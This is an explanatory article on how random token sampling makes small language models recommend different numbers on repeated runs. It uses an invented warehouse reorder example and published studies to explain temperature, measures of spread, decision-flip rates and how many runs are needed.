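# Run-to-run variation in the numbers small language models recommend, and its effect on automated decisions

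## Small language models that recommend numbers

A language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. Companies and researchers increasingly build language models into automated software, where the model outputs a number that triggers an action. Most language models generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different numbers on different runs, which is called run-to-run variation.

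A parts warehouse might use a small language model, running on a back-office computer, to set reorder quantities. Each night the model reads a summary of one part's stock: how many units are on the shelf, how many left this week, and how long the supplier takes to deliver. It returns a recommended quantity, and other software sends the order without human review. An order of 50 units or more also triggers a bulk contract with the supplier. If the model returns 50 tonight, it may return 40 or 100 when given the same text again under the same settings. Run-to-run variation alone can therefore determine whether the firm enters a bulk contract.

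The warehouse is invented. Its ingredients are not, and most of them already appear together in published systems.

### What counts as small, and why people choose it

Engineers measure a language model's size by its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts and that stay fixed during use. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper that argues for wider use of small models, defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers fast enough to be practical for one user. By that definition, the paper counted most models under 10 billion parameters as small in 2025. A workable definition is a model with up to roughly 10 billion parameters that runs on a single machine. This excludes hosted "mini" models, because the companies that sell them run them on their own servers and do not disclose their size.

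The most obvious reason to choose a small model is that it is cheaper to run. The same position paper estimates that serving a 7-billion-parameter model takes 10 to 30 times fewer resources than serving one of 70 to 175 billion, counting delay, energy and computation. Small models can also run on cheap hardware. *AdaHome* (2026), a home assistant that turns spoken-style instructions into device commands, ran a 3-billion-parameter model on a computer worth about £200 to £300.

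Privacy and offline use tend to matter most in industry. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a cloud model brings unpredictable delays and requires a plant to send sensitive operating data to an outside company. A local model keeps the data in the building and keeps working when the connection fails. For the warehouse, that data would include its suppliers, prices and sales.

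Speed is a less certain advantage, because a small model produces each word quickly but may need more attempts. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained took 3.84 seconds per decision on average, compared with 4.50 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 6.28 for DeepSeek-V3. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) reports the reverse on a planning task, where a local Llama model took about 37 seconds on the largest problems and GPT-4o took about 4. Much of that gap came from failed attempts, because the local model needed an average of 3.6 corrections per problem and GPT-4o needed 0.25.

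### Where models already propose quantities

Two of the clearest examples come from temperature control. Vyas and Mercangöz had language models set the power of two small heaters, between 0 and 0.3 watts each, to hold an average temperature while a fan cooled one of them. The local models, Llama 3.2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, ran on one consumer graphics card and controlled a simulated copy of the apparatus. They were much less accurate than a conventional controller, with time-weighted average errors of 1.88 and 2.12 against its 0.21, but the researchers still considered them attractive for offline and private use. In the later study by Wang and colleagues, including Vyas and Mercangöz, the model picks one of five heating or cooling levels at each step. Across 15,000 simulated steps, its choice matched an expert rule 91.5% of the time, with help from a second model that supplied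 hints after a mismatch.

Researchers have also tested language models on tasks similar to purchasing. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave three models, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama model running locally, a standard inventory problem in which they had to decide how many units to order before knowing demand, and leftover stock was worthless. In one version, each unit cost 3 francs and sold for 12, and demand was equally likely to fall anywhere from 1 to 300. The most profitable order on average covers demand with probability (12 − 3)/12, or 75%, which means ordering 225 units. The Llama model ordered 147.72 on average, close to the middle of the demand range. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) uses a prompt that closely resembles the warehouse one. The model is given current stock, unfilled orders,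 the last delivery and the weekly cost of holding a case of beer or being short of one, and has to decide how many cases to buy that week.

The closest published example of this variation comes from machine learning. Before training a model, an engineer must choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how large a correction the training program makes at each step. Naphade, Bansal and Pareek (2025), in *Small LLMs with Expert Blocks Are Good Enough for Hyperparamter Tuning*, built a loop in which a language model proposes these settings, software trains with them, and the results go back to the model for another proposal. In a preliminary test, they gave several local models the same prompt ten times, asking for the best learning rate. The smaller models' answers varied widely, and some replies contained no usable number. The team then built its main system on models with 14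 and 32 billion parameters, which are above the usual limit for "small".

All of these systems are research prototypes, and most have a safeguard between the model's recommendation and the action. In the study by Wang and colleagues, if the model keeps disagreeing with the expert rule, the software applies the rule's answer. *SAIR* (2026) uses hosted mini models or a local 32-billion-parameter model to decide how many copies of each stage of a service to run. It allows a change of at most two copies per step and a maximum of eight copies of any one stage. *Mimir* (2026) lets a 14-billion-parameter model propose irrigation but never gives it direct access to the valve controls.

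Such checks can reject a large share of a model's proposals. In *Large Language Models for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Kara, Mate and colleagues had models adjust transmission power and message routing in a simulated sensor network. The models worked inside a conventional control loop, which discarded 5.6% of proposals from the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and 42.4% from the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3 for breaking the network's rules. In *Experiment B*, Rayar describes a 3-billion-parameter model for controlling an industrial fluid process and reports an invented-content rate of 39.2%. Rayar considers a safety layer essential for this reason. The warehouse has no such layer, and a simple limit on order size would not help much, since 40, 50 and 100 are all plausible orders.

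### How a model arrives at a number

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, digits or groups of digits. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each step, the model scores every token in that vocabulary as a candidate for the next one.

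*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, explains how a model scores each possible next token. The model converts the text so far into a list of numbers that summarises it. Every token in the vocabulary has a learned list of the same length. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and adds a constant learned for that token. The result is the token's raw score, called its logit. In a toy example with two-entry lists, a text summary of (1.0, 0.5), a token list of (2.0, 1.0) and a constant of zero give a logit of 1.0 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 2.5. Real models do the same with lists of a thousand entries or more.

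Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, exp is the exponential function, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to one. T is the temperature, which the operator sets. Each logit is divided by T before the exponential is applied, so lowering the temperature widens the gaps between the logits and raising it narrows them.

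Hydari and Iqbal carry four logits through the formula: 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Suppose these are the warehouse model's scores for 50, 40, 100 and 10 units, and suppose for simplicity that each quantity is a single token (many models assemble a number digit by digit). The probabilities are then:

| Recommended order | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
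| 40 units | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| 100 units | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| 10 units | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The software then picks a token, a step called decoding. It usually does this by sampling, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. At a temperature of 1, a hundred runs on the same stock summary would produce 50 units about 64 times, 40 units about 20 times and 100 units about 14 times. The model computes the same logits in every run, so the spread comes entirely from the random draw.

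Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token, here 50, instead of drawing one at random. Operators usually select it by setting the temperature to zero. The formula divides by the temperature, so it cannot use zero, and most software switches to greedy decoding at that setting. Greedy decoding should return the same number every time, but small differences in how a server does its arithmetic can still change the result.

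Two further settings trim the list of candidates before a draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. With k set to 2 and a temperature of 1, the warehouse model could return only 50, with probability 0.76, or 40, with probability 0.24. Top-p sampling keeps the shortest list of most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach p. At p = 0.9 that list holds 50, 40 and 100, leaving out only 10. At p = 0.8 it holds just 50 and 40. The length of a top-p list therefore depends on how concentrated the probabilities are, whereas a top-k list always has k tokens. Both settings remove unlikely answers, but repeated runs can still return different numbers when two answers are likely.

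After the software picks a token, it adds it to the text, and the model scores the options for the next token. If the model writes a sentence of explanation before its number, a different word early in that sentence changes the text the model uses to score the number.

Published systems use different decoding settings for similar jobs. *AdaHome* decodes greedily. Vyas and Mercangöz set the temperature to zero and top-p to 0.1 for reproducibility. Liu and colleagues chose a temperature of 1.0 so that their models would vary somewhat as people do, and *SAIR* uses 1.0 because the reasoning models it supports require it. An operator who wants no random sampling may therefore find that the chosen model does not allow it.

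### What counts as the same prompt

Two different recommendations for the same part show run-to-run variation only if the text, the model and the settings were identical. The warehouse would have an example if it stored Tuesday night's prompt, ran it twice through the same model file at the same temperature, and got 40 and then 100. A different time stamp at the top of the stock summary is enough to make two prompts different.

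People often treat runs of reworded prompts as repeated runs of the same prompt. Listing a supplier's delivery time before the stock level instead of after it keeps the facts the same but changes the order of the tokens, and so changes the logits. The effect can be large in small models. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, naming the rivers in both orders. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 was about twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model tended to favour. This effect would also appear with greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling.

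An update changes the model's parameters, and therefore every logit. After the warehouse's technician installs a newer release, a prompt that returned 50 on most nights now returns 40 on most nights. Unlike the variation between runs, this change begins on a particular date and persists.

Changed input is the hardest cause of variation to notice, because the operator may have changed nothing. Many systems include a retrieval step, which searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model reads it. The search might return a supplier's notice about delays on Monday and an old price list on Tuesday, so the model receives different text even though the operator's question is identical. Hydari and Iqbal class this as a failure to repeat the call, and their remedy is to save the full text that reached the model and replay it exactly.

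Two of the published experiments mix run-to-run variation with the effects of changed input. Liu and colleagues ran each condition ten times, but with a different sequence of customer demand each time, and from the second round on, the prompt reported the previous round's sales. Kara and colleagues also repeated each configuration ten times, with random seeds (the starting values for a computer's random draws) that altered the simulated network's behaviour as well as the model's. The averages from these experiments cannot separate the two sources of variation. Naphade and colleagues ran a cleaner test by making ten identical requests for a learning rate.

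## How the spread between repeated runs is measured

Suppose the warehouse's technician saves one night's prompt and runs it ten times through the same model at the same settings. The model recommends 40, 40, 50, 40, 45, 50, 40, 50, 40 and 100 units. The mean is 49.5, just under the 50 units that trigger the bulk contract, yet four of the ten runs would have triggered it. The median, halfway between the two middle answers when all ten are sorted by size, is 42.5.

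How large the spread looks depends on the measure, and on whether the run that returned 100 happened to be among the ten.

| Measure | All ten answers | Without the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 49.5 | 43.9 |
| Median | 42.5 | 40 |
| Standard deviation | 18.3 | 4.9 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Range | 60 | 10 |
| Middle half of the answers | 40 to 50 | 40 to 50 |
| Pairs of runs with the same number | 29% | 36% |
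| Pairs of runs with different decisions | 53% | 50% |

### How far apart the answers lie

The standard deviation is the most common measure of spread. To calculate it, the technician subtracts the mean from each answer, squares the differences, adds them up, divides by one less than the number of runs, and takes the square root:

s = sqrt( sum_i (x_i − m)² / (n − 1) )

Here x_i is the answer from run i, m is the mean and n is the number of runs. Squaring gives distant answers a lot of weight. The 100 lies 50.5 units from the mean and contributes 84% of the sum, so removing it lowers the standard deviation from 18.3 to 4.9. Nine of the ten orders lie between 40 and 50, but someone who saw only the 18.3 might imagine them scattered fairly evenly around 50. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) left standard deviations out of the results in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* for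 a related reason. When they ran two larger models 20 times on the same mathematics questions, the accuracy scores did not follow a bell curve, and the mean and median were far from the most common score.

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, here 18.3/49.5 = 0.37. It has no units, so the technician can compare a part ordered in tens with one ordered in thousands. Lehmann and colleagues applied it to reworded prompts, but the formula is the same for identical ones. They describe 0.05 as a tight cluster and 0.4 as a wide spread, and illustrate the wide spread with answers of 500, 1,000 and 1,500. Those answers give 0.41 if the sum of squared deviations is divided by three and 0.50 if it is divided by two, so the divisor a study uses matters when there are very few runs.

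Lehmann and colleagues also entered a zero whenever a model failed to give a number. This penalises failures, but it mixes them with variation in the numbers themselves. If the warehouse's tenth run had produced no usable number instead of 100, entering a zero would have given the same coefficient of variation, 0.37, even though the warehouse would have ordered nothing rather than far too much stock. It is therefore better to count unusable replies separately.

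The coefficient is also unreliable when the mean is close to zero. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a value of 7.4 for changes in a model's accuracy and attributes it to a near-zero average rather than an unusually wide spread. The warehouse would have this problem if its model recommended changes to a standing order and the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out.

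The range is the largest answer minus the smallest. It depends on only two runs and can only stay the same or grow as more are added, so a range over five runs is not comparable with one over fifty. But it provides a simple, strict test for comparing two systems. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) require at least five repeats when they test a change to an automated assistant. They record "no result" unless the change in score exceeds the sum of the two versions' ranges plus a fixed margin.

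A quarter of the answers lie at or below the 25th percentile and three quarters at or below the 75th, so the range between them covers the middle half. In the warehouse example, this range is 40 to 50 units with or without the answer of 100, so it describes a typical night well but gives little indication of how extreme a bad night can be. A high percentile would be a better indicator, but ten runs are too few to estimate it. For example, the 95th percentile of these answers is 100 if the software picks an actual answer and 77.5 if it interpolates between the two largest.

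### Why text comparison misleads

All of these measures need a number, but a language model returns text. Many studies compare the text directly, often with edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. "40 units" and "40" are six edits apart although they recommend the same order, while "40" and "400" are one edit apart despite a tenfold difference. Some studies divide the distance by the length of the longer string, but the first pair still scores higher (0.75) than the second (0.33). *MindCopilot* (2026) gives a scientific example in which changing a temperature from 273 K to 298 K counts as a trivial edit.

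Measures of word overlap can also miss a large change in a recommended number. Jaccard similarity divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number that appear in either. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports an average of 0.97 for repeated answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at temperature zero. Two recommendations that each contain 50 distinct words and differ only in saying 40 or 400 would score almost as high, at 0.96, because they share 49 of 51 words.

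More sophisticated text measures do not necessarily help. BERTScore uses a language model to represent each token as a list of numbers, then matches it with the most similar token in the other text. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested it on financial sentences that differed only in their numbers. BERTScore gave "Revenue increased by 4%" a higher similarity score with the 40% version of the sentence (0.9764) than with the 3.56% version (0.9639). In a harder test, BERTScore was used to identify which of two unrelated sentence pairs had the smaller numerical difference. On one set of edits it was right about 48% of the time, no better than guessing.

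The remedy is to extract the number first and then compare values. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, a study of financial tasks, did this alongside a text comparison. Their software removes commas and puts percentages and signs into a standard form. It then counts two answers as different if they cite different sources or if any number differs by more than a 5% tolerance, chosen to match accounting practice. For an original value a and a repeated value b, a 5% rule is:

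|a − b| / |a| > 0.05

The published formula omits the division and compares the plain difference with 0.05. Read literally, it would flag orders of 40 and 40.1 units but accept interest rates of 0.02 and 0.06, although one is three times the other. Anyone who reuses the rule should include the division. Even with the division, the rule would accept the paper's example of an unacceptable change, $1.05 million in place of $1.00 million, because the difference is exactly 5% and the rule flags only differences above 5%.

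### Agreement and decision flips

Exact agreement measures whether repeated answers are identical, and it can be calculated in several ways. The strictest version requires every answer to be the same, so the warehouse prompt fails. A second version is the share of runs that give the most common answer. Half of the ten warehouse runs give 40, so the share is 50%. A third version is the share of pairs of runs that match. Ten runs form 45 pairs, and 13 of them, or 29%, match.

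Atil and colleagues used the strict version. Their total agreement rate is the percentage of test questions on which all runs agree, whether or not the answer is right. They calculated it for both the full text and the extracted answer. For Llama 3 8B on European history questions, with ten runs at temperature zero, the text was identical on 7.3% of questions and the answer on 82.4%. The strict version tends to fall as runs are added. If a model gives its usual answer 95% of the time, five runs will all give that answer 77% of the time, and ten runs 60% of the time.

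For models that work in several steps, such as looking up records before deciding, a study also has to choose whether to compare the decisions, the steps or both. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, replayed financial tasks and found that decisions agreed 94–95% of the time, while the sequences of lookups behind them, including inputs and results, agreed only 45–52% of the time. Steps can also be more consistent than decisions. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), one model repeated its sequence of steps on 46 of 50 compliance cases but its decision on only 43. The decision determines how much an automated order costs, but the steps matter more to an auditor trying to reconstruct why the model made that decision.

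Exact agreement counts 40 and 41 as different, just as it does 40 and 400. Allowing a tolerance fixes that, but the agreement rate then depends on the tolerance chosen. At 5%, no two different warehouse answers count as equal, so the rate stays at 29%. At 12.5% of the smaller number, 45 agrees with both 40 and 50, and the rate rises to 47%. But 40 and 50 still disagree with each other, so a tolerance does not divide the answers into separate groups. It can also hide the most important difference, since orders of 49 and 50 units are only 2% apart but only one of them triggers the contract.

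The decision-flip rate is the share of pairs of runs that lead to different decisions. Four of the ten answers trigger the contract and six do not, so 4 × 6 = 24 of the 45 pairs differ, or 53%. Over many runs, the rate approaches 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs that trigger the action. This limit is highest, at 50%, when half the runs trigger the action. The rate in a small sample can be slightly higher because no run is paired with itself.

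Some studies compare every run with the first one instead. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), which tests systems that recommend actions for students, submits each case ten times and reports the share of later runs that recommend a different action from the first. In the warehouse example, the first answer was 40, and four of the nine later runs led to a different decision, a rate of 44%. If one of the 50s had come first, the same ten answers would have given a rate of 67%. Comparing all pairs gives the same result whatever the order.

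A flip rate doesn't measure the size of a change, so orders of 50 and 100 units count as the same decision. It also depends on the threshold as much as on the model. If the contract began at 60 units, the warehouse's rate would fall to 20%, and if it began at 30, the rate would be zero. The technician therefore needs the flip rate to see how often the contract depends on chance, and a measure in units to see how much stock is affected.

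### How a stable average hides unstable items

Most published figures on run-to-run variation describe a model's overall score on a set of test items, which can be very steady even when individual answers change. Singh and Vempati (2026), in *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, asked models to prepare instructions for particle physics software and graded the output with fixed code. They ran ten locally served models five times each, with the same prompts and settings. Several of the ten have more than 10 billion parameters, so the results don't describe only small models.

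On the 28 main tasks, each graded from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of a model's overall score across its five runs averaged 0.0126. The number of tasks a model passed differed by at most three between its best and worst runs. But 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task, or about five per model, changed between pass and fail at least once. The overall scores stayed steady because a task that newly passed often offset one that newly failed. If each of those five tasks independently had an even chance of passing, the number of passes would have a standard deviation of about 1.1, and the observed average was 0.94. Partial credit steadied the scores further, since one wrong setting, such as a beam energy, could make a model fail a task while lowering its score only slightly. The count of 49 is probably too low, because a combination that fails one run in twenty has a 77% chance of passing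 all five runs and not being counted.

Larger test sets make the average score steadier, but they don't make any single answer more dependable. In *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) repeated one test of 100 questions about directions and another of 5,760. At default settings, every model needed fewer repeats of the larger test for a precise estimate of its average score.

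In the experiments by Atil and colleagues, Llama 3 8B had a median accuracy of 22.5% on college mathematics. Across ten runs, it answered 50% of the questions correctly at least once but only 4% correctly every time. Questionnaire answers also vary between runs, though less. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 50 models three rating questions twice with identical prompts. The two answers matched in 70.5% of valid pairs, even though a combined score over 35 repeated questions was reproducible.

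Pass-or-fail results can also hide variation when every run has the same outcome. Singh and Vempati ran the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder 100 times on one prompt, and it failed every time. In 58 of the answers, some of the requested physics was wrong or missing, while in the other 42 the only errors were in syntax or format. Consistent failure is a case of bias, and detecting bias takes more than repeated runs.

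A steady average over hundreds of parts gives the warehouse little protection, because it acts on each number separately and ordering too much of one part does not make up for a shortage of another. The technician needs the spread for each part, or at least the share of parts whose decision changes between runs.

### How many runs are enough

The number of runs needed depends on whether the technician wants to estimate the average or find rare exceptions. The uncertainty in an average is its standard error, s/sqrt(n). For the ten warehouse answers, this is 18.3/sqrt(10), or 5.8 units. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. Estimating the average order to within 2 units with 95% confidence would take about 320 runs.

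The number of runs needed to find a rare answer requires a different calculation. If an answer appears with probability p, the chance of missing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small. An order of 100 that appears in one run in ten therefore takes about 30 runs to find with 95% confidence. With only ten runs, the technician would miss it 35% of the time and would then report a standard deviation nearer 5 than 18.

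Data in *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (Hirschenberger, Segal and Ben Zion, 2026) show that estimating a mean score can take far fewer runs than detecting a rare one. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large hosted model, score one photograph of a lecture board 5,000 times. For organisation, it gave 9 out of 10 in 664 runs, 8 in 4,325 and 7 in 11. They drew random subsets of these results, found that the error of the mean fell roughly as 1/sqrt(n), and settled on 50 runs per image. That is ample for the mean, because the standard deviation is about 0.34 and the standard error at 50 runs is about 0.05. But a score of 7 has a probability of 0.22%, so 50 runs would include no 7s about 90% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one would require almost 1,400 runs.

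By the same arithmetic, if n runs produce no exception, the true exception rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Khatchadourian and Franco used 16 runs per condition, and where all 16 outputs were identical, they reported a 95% interval of 80.6% to 100% for the true rate of identical outputs. The model could therefore still deviate almost one time in five. The warehouse's contract rate is even less certain, since four triggers in ten runs give a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 69% by the same method.

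Blackwell and colleagues recommend a prediction interval, which estimates where a future result will fall:

m ± t × s × sqrt(1/n + 1/n′)

Here n is the number of runs already made, n′ is the number of future runs to be averaged, and t is a multiplier from a standard statistical table. The formula has been applied to average test scores, where it works well, but it works badly for a single order. With n′ = 1, the ten warehouse answers give an interval from 6 to 93 units, which excludes the 100 that has already occurred and includes many quantities the model has never recommended. The formula assumes a smooth bell curve, but the model's answers are a few separate round numbers, so a count of each answer is more informative.

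### Variation between items and within an item

When a study runs many items several times each, the answers vary because the items call for different numbers and because the model gives different numbers for the same item. Only the second is run-to-run variation. It is measured by the within-item variance, W, which is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the repeated answers for each item, averaged over all items. The between-item variance, B, measures the differences between items. It is the variance of the items' averages minus W/n, where n is the number of runs per item. Subtracting W/n corrects for the averages still containing some noise from the repeats.

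Studies often report the share B/(B + W), which can be high even when the spread between runs is not small. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) asked a model for three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses and found that roughly 96% of the variance lay between responses. Because variance is a squared quantity, the remaining 4% corresponds to a within-item standard deviation about one fifth as large as the total standard deviation.

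The between-item share of the variance also depends on how much the items differ. Suppose the orders recommended for each part in a warehouse have a standard deviation of 18.3 units across repeated runs. If the parts' average orders have a standard deviation of 500 units, the between-item share is 99.9%. If their averages have a standard deviation of 20 units, the share drops to 54%, even though the run-to-run variation is the same.

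*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for checking which brands models recommend, measures how well averages over n runs distinguish items. Its formula for this reliability is B/(B + W/n), where B is the variance between items and W is the variance between repeated runs of the same item. In one of its datasets, 83.8% of the variance lay between combinations of model and question, and one or two runs per question were enough to reach a reliability of 0.80. For five prompts within a single model, Gemini, reliability was only 0.27 after five runs. Reaching 0.80 would take an estimated 56 runs, with no finite upper limit on the estimate. Those prompts differed much less from one another, so a number of runs that suits one set of items may be far too few for another.

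The split also shows whether further repeats are worth paying for. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times each, at a temperature of 0.3. For N problems and R runs, the variance of the overall score is:

(B + W/R) / N

More runs shrink only the second term. On average, 79.7% of problems passed all five times or failed all five times, so W was small. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's margin of error by only 14%, and adding problems would have helped more. That conclusion applies to estimates of how a model performs on programming problems in general. The warehouse has a fixed list of parts, so B describes its stock and adds no uncertainty to its average. The remaining uncertainty is W/(N × R), which more runs reduce.

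Treating all the answers as one large sample gives the wrong margin of error. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling the 495 results for each model made the margin about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same 99 problems.

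## How random token choice produces different numbers

In the ten warehouse runs, the same prompt produced orders of 40, 45, 50 and 100 units because the model drew tokens at random. Most numbers take several tokens to write, and the effect of a draw depends on which part of the number it changes. A different first digit can turn 40 into 50, while an extra digit at the end can turn 40 into 400.

### Writing a number digit by digit

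Many tokenizers give each digit its own token. To order 40 units, the model produces "4", then "0", then a token that ends the number, such as a space or a full stop. The probabilities at each step depend on the digits already written, and the probability of the whole number is their product:

P(40) = P("4") × P("0" after "4") × P(end after "40")

If the three probabilities are 0.546, 0.95 and 0.99, the model returns 40 in about 51% of runs. If the remaining 1% at the last step goes to another zero, and the model then stops, the order would be for 400 units instead of 40 in about one run in 190.

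Spithourakis and Riedel (2018), in *Numeracy for Language Models*, built a small network on this formula, with twelve possible symbols: the ten digits, a decimal point and an end marker. They distinguish a number, which is a quantity, from a numeral, the string of symbols that represents it. A language model assigns probabilities to numerals rather than to the quantities they represent.

A single symbol can also change the size of a decimal. The learning rates 0.01 and 0.001 have the same first three characters, but the fourth makes one ten times the other. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) point out in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* that the decimal point and the end of a number often come late, so its order of magnitude can still be undecided after several tokens.

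Other tokenizers store groups of up to three digits as single tokens, so a model that uses one can produce 40, 50, 100 or 400 in a single random draw.

### The reorder example at three temperatures

Suppose the warehouse model's logits for the first digit are 2.0 for "4", 1.7 for "5" and −0.4 for "1", and that these digits always lead to 40, 50 and 100. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 5.47 and 0.67, which add up to 13.53. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.546, 0.404 and 0.050. The other columns repeat the calculation after dividing the logits by 0.5 or 2.

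| | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 40 units | 0.642 | 0.546 | 0.463 |
| Probability of 50 units | 0.352 | 0.404 | 0.398 |
| Probability of 100 units | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.139 |
| Mean order | 43.8 | 47.0 | 52.3 |
| Standard deviation | 6.3 | 13.0 | 19.7 |
| Chance of the bulk contract | 36% | 45% | 54% |
| Chance that two runs differ on the contract | 46% | 50% | 50% |

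The model's orders cluster at certain values. At a temperature of 1, the average order is 47 units, but the model never orders 47. 95% of orders lie within one standard deviation of the mean, compared with about 68% in a bell curve, and the rest are all for 100 units.

Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 also halves the standard deviation, but it does little to make the warehouse's decisions less random. About 94% of the fall in variance comes from orders of 100 becoming rarer. The logits for "4" and "5" are so close that 50 remains a common answer, and two runs still lead to different decisions about the contract 46% of the time.

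Lowering the temperature also changes the average order, because it moves probability towards the highest-scoring token. Here that token leads to the smallest order, so the average falls. Greedy decoding would always order 40 units, seven fewer than the average at a temperature of 1. If "1" had the highest score, lowering the temperature would instead raise the average towards 100. A firm that lowers the temperature to steady its orders may therefore also change how much stock it buys.

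An extra final digit can widen the spread more than any of this. If 1% of the runs that reach 40 at a temperature of 1 add another zero, making 400, the mean rises only from 47 to 49, but the standard deviation rises from 13 to 29. *Decoding-based Regression* (Song and Bahri, 2025) describes the same problem in models they trained to predict numbers. A tiny chance of an enormous value can distort the average, because some tokens affect a number's size far more than others. Song and Bahri suggest lower temperatures, top-k or top-p as possible filters. In the warehouse example, a temperature of 0.5 would cut the 1% chance of an extra zero to about 0.01%.

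Published results show similar clustering. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) repeatedly asked models for six numbers from 1 to 49, which allows almost 14 million combinations. In each of six model configurations, a single combination made up between 22.5% and 68.0% of the valid answers. A model that keeps repeating a few combinations can still produce several different tickets, which someone might mistake for wide sampling.

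Clustering can also depend on the rating scale in the prompt. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), the hosted model GPT-5-mini gave the top score of 5.0 in 78.9% of its ratings on a five-point scale. On an unusual scale from 3.7 to 4.7, its most common rating was 4.6, just below the maximum. These ratings cover many different items, so they show which scores the model gives most often but not how much its rating of a single item varies between runs.

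### Models trained to predict quantities

Language models can predict quantities well by writing digits one at a time if they are trained to do so. Song and Bahri call this method decoding-based regression, where regression means predicting a number from data. A conventional system outputs either one number or the centre and width of a bell curve, while a system that writes digits can represent almost any distribution, including one with separate peaks at 40 and 50.

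Song and Bahri describe the process as a tree. In the binary version, for numbers between 0 and 1, the first token chooses the lower or upper half of the range, and each later token halves what remains. For example, the tokens 0, 1, 1 narrow the range from 0–1 to 0–½, then ¼–½, then ⅜–½. More tokens give finer resolution, but the model needs more examples to learn how probability divides among the smaller intervals. When they fitted a bell curve with 16,384 examples, the error was lowest at about five tokens, or 32 intervals.

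*Regression Language Models for Code* (Akhauri, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a 300-million-parameter model to predict properties such as a program's memory use. The model writes the sign and the power of ten before the digits, so 72.5 becomes a plus sign, an exponent of −1 and the digits 725. This fixes the order of magnitude at the start, so it no longer depends on when the model stops writing digits. For two solutions to the same programming problem, the model predicted 5,488 and 10,489.5 bytes, and the measured values were 5,464 and 9,672. In the paper's comparisons, writing digits gave better predictions than a conventional output trained to minimise squared error.

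These systems learned from many examples of the quantity they predict, and their software allows only valid numbers. A general-purpose model used in a warehouse usually has neither advantage.

### Why ordinary training ignores numerical distance

Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss, a measure of error. The usual loss for language models is cross-entropy, the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct tokens in the text. It does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong tokens.

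Suppose the correct order is 40 units, and two models each give 40 a probability of 90%. The first model gives the other 10% to 41, and the second gives it to 400. Both have a cross-entropy of −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, although the second model's mistakes would be far more expensive.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does distinguish them. For every possible threshold, it compares the model's probability that the answer is at or below the threshold with the truth, which is 0 or 1, then squares the differences and adds them up. The model that sometimes returns 41 is wrong by 0.1 at one threshold, so its score is 0.01. The one that sometimes returns 400 is wrong by 0.1 at 360 thresholds, from 40 to 399, so its score is 3.6.

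Other methods add a penalty at each digit. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. One, Number Token Loss, multiplies the probability of each wrong digit by its distance from the correct one. If the correct digit is 4, a 10% probability of "3" adds 0.1 to the penalty and a 10% probability of "7" adds 0.3. The paper's own method, SMMD, treats digits as more similar the closer they are. At its standard setting, the main part of the penalty is about six times as large for the "7" as for the "3".

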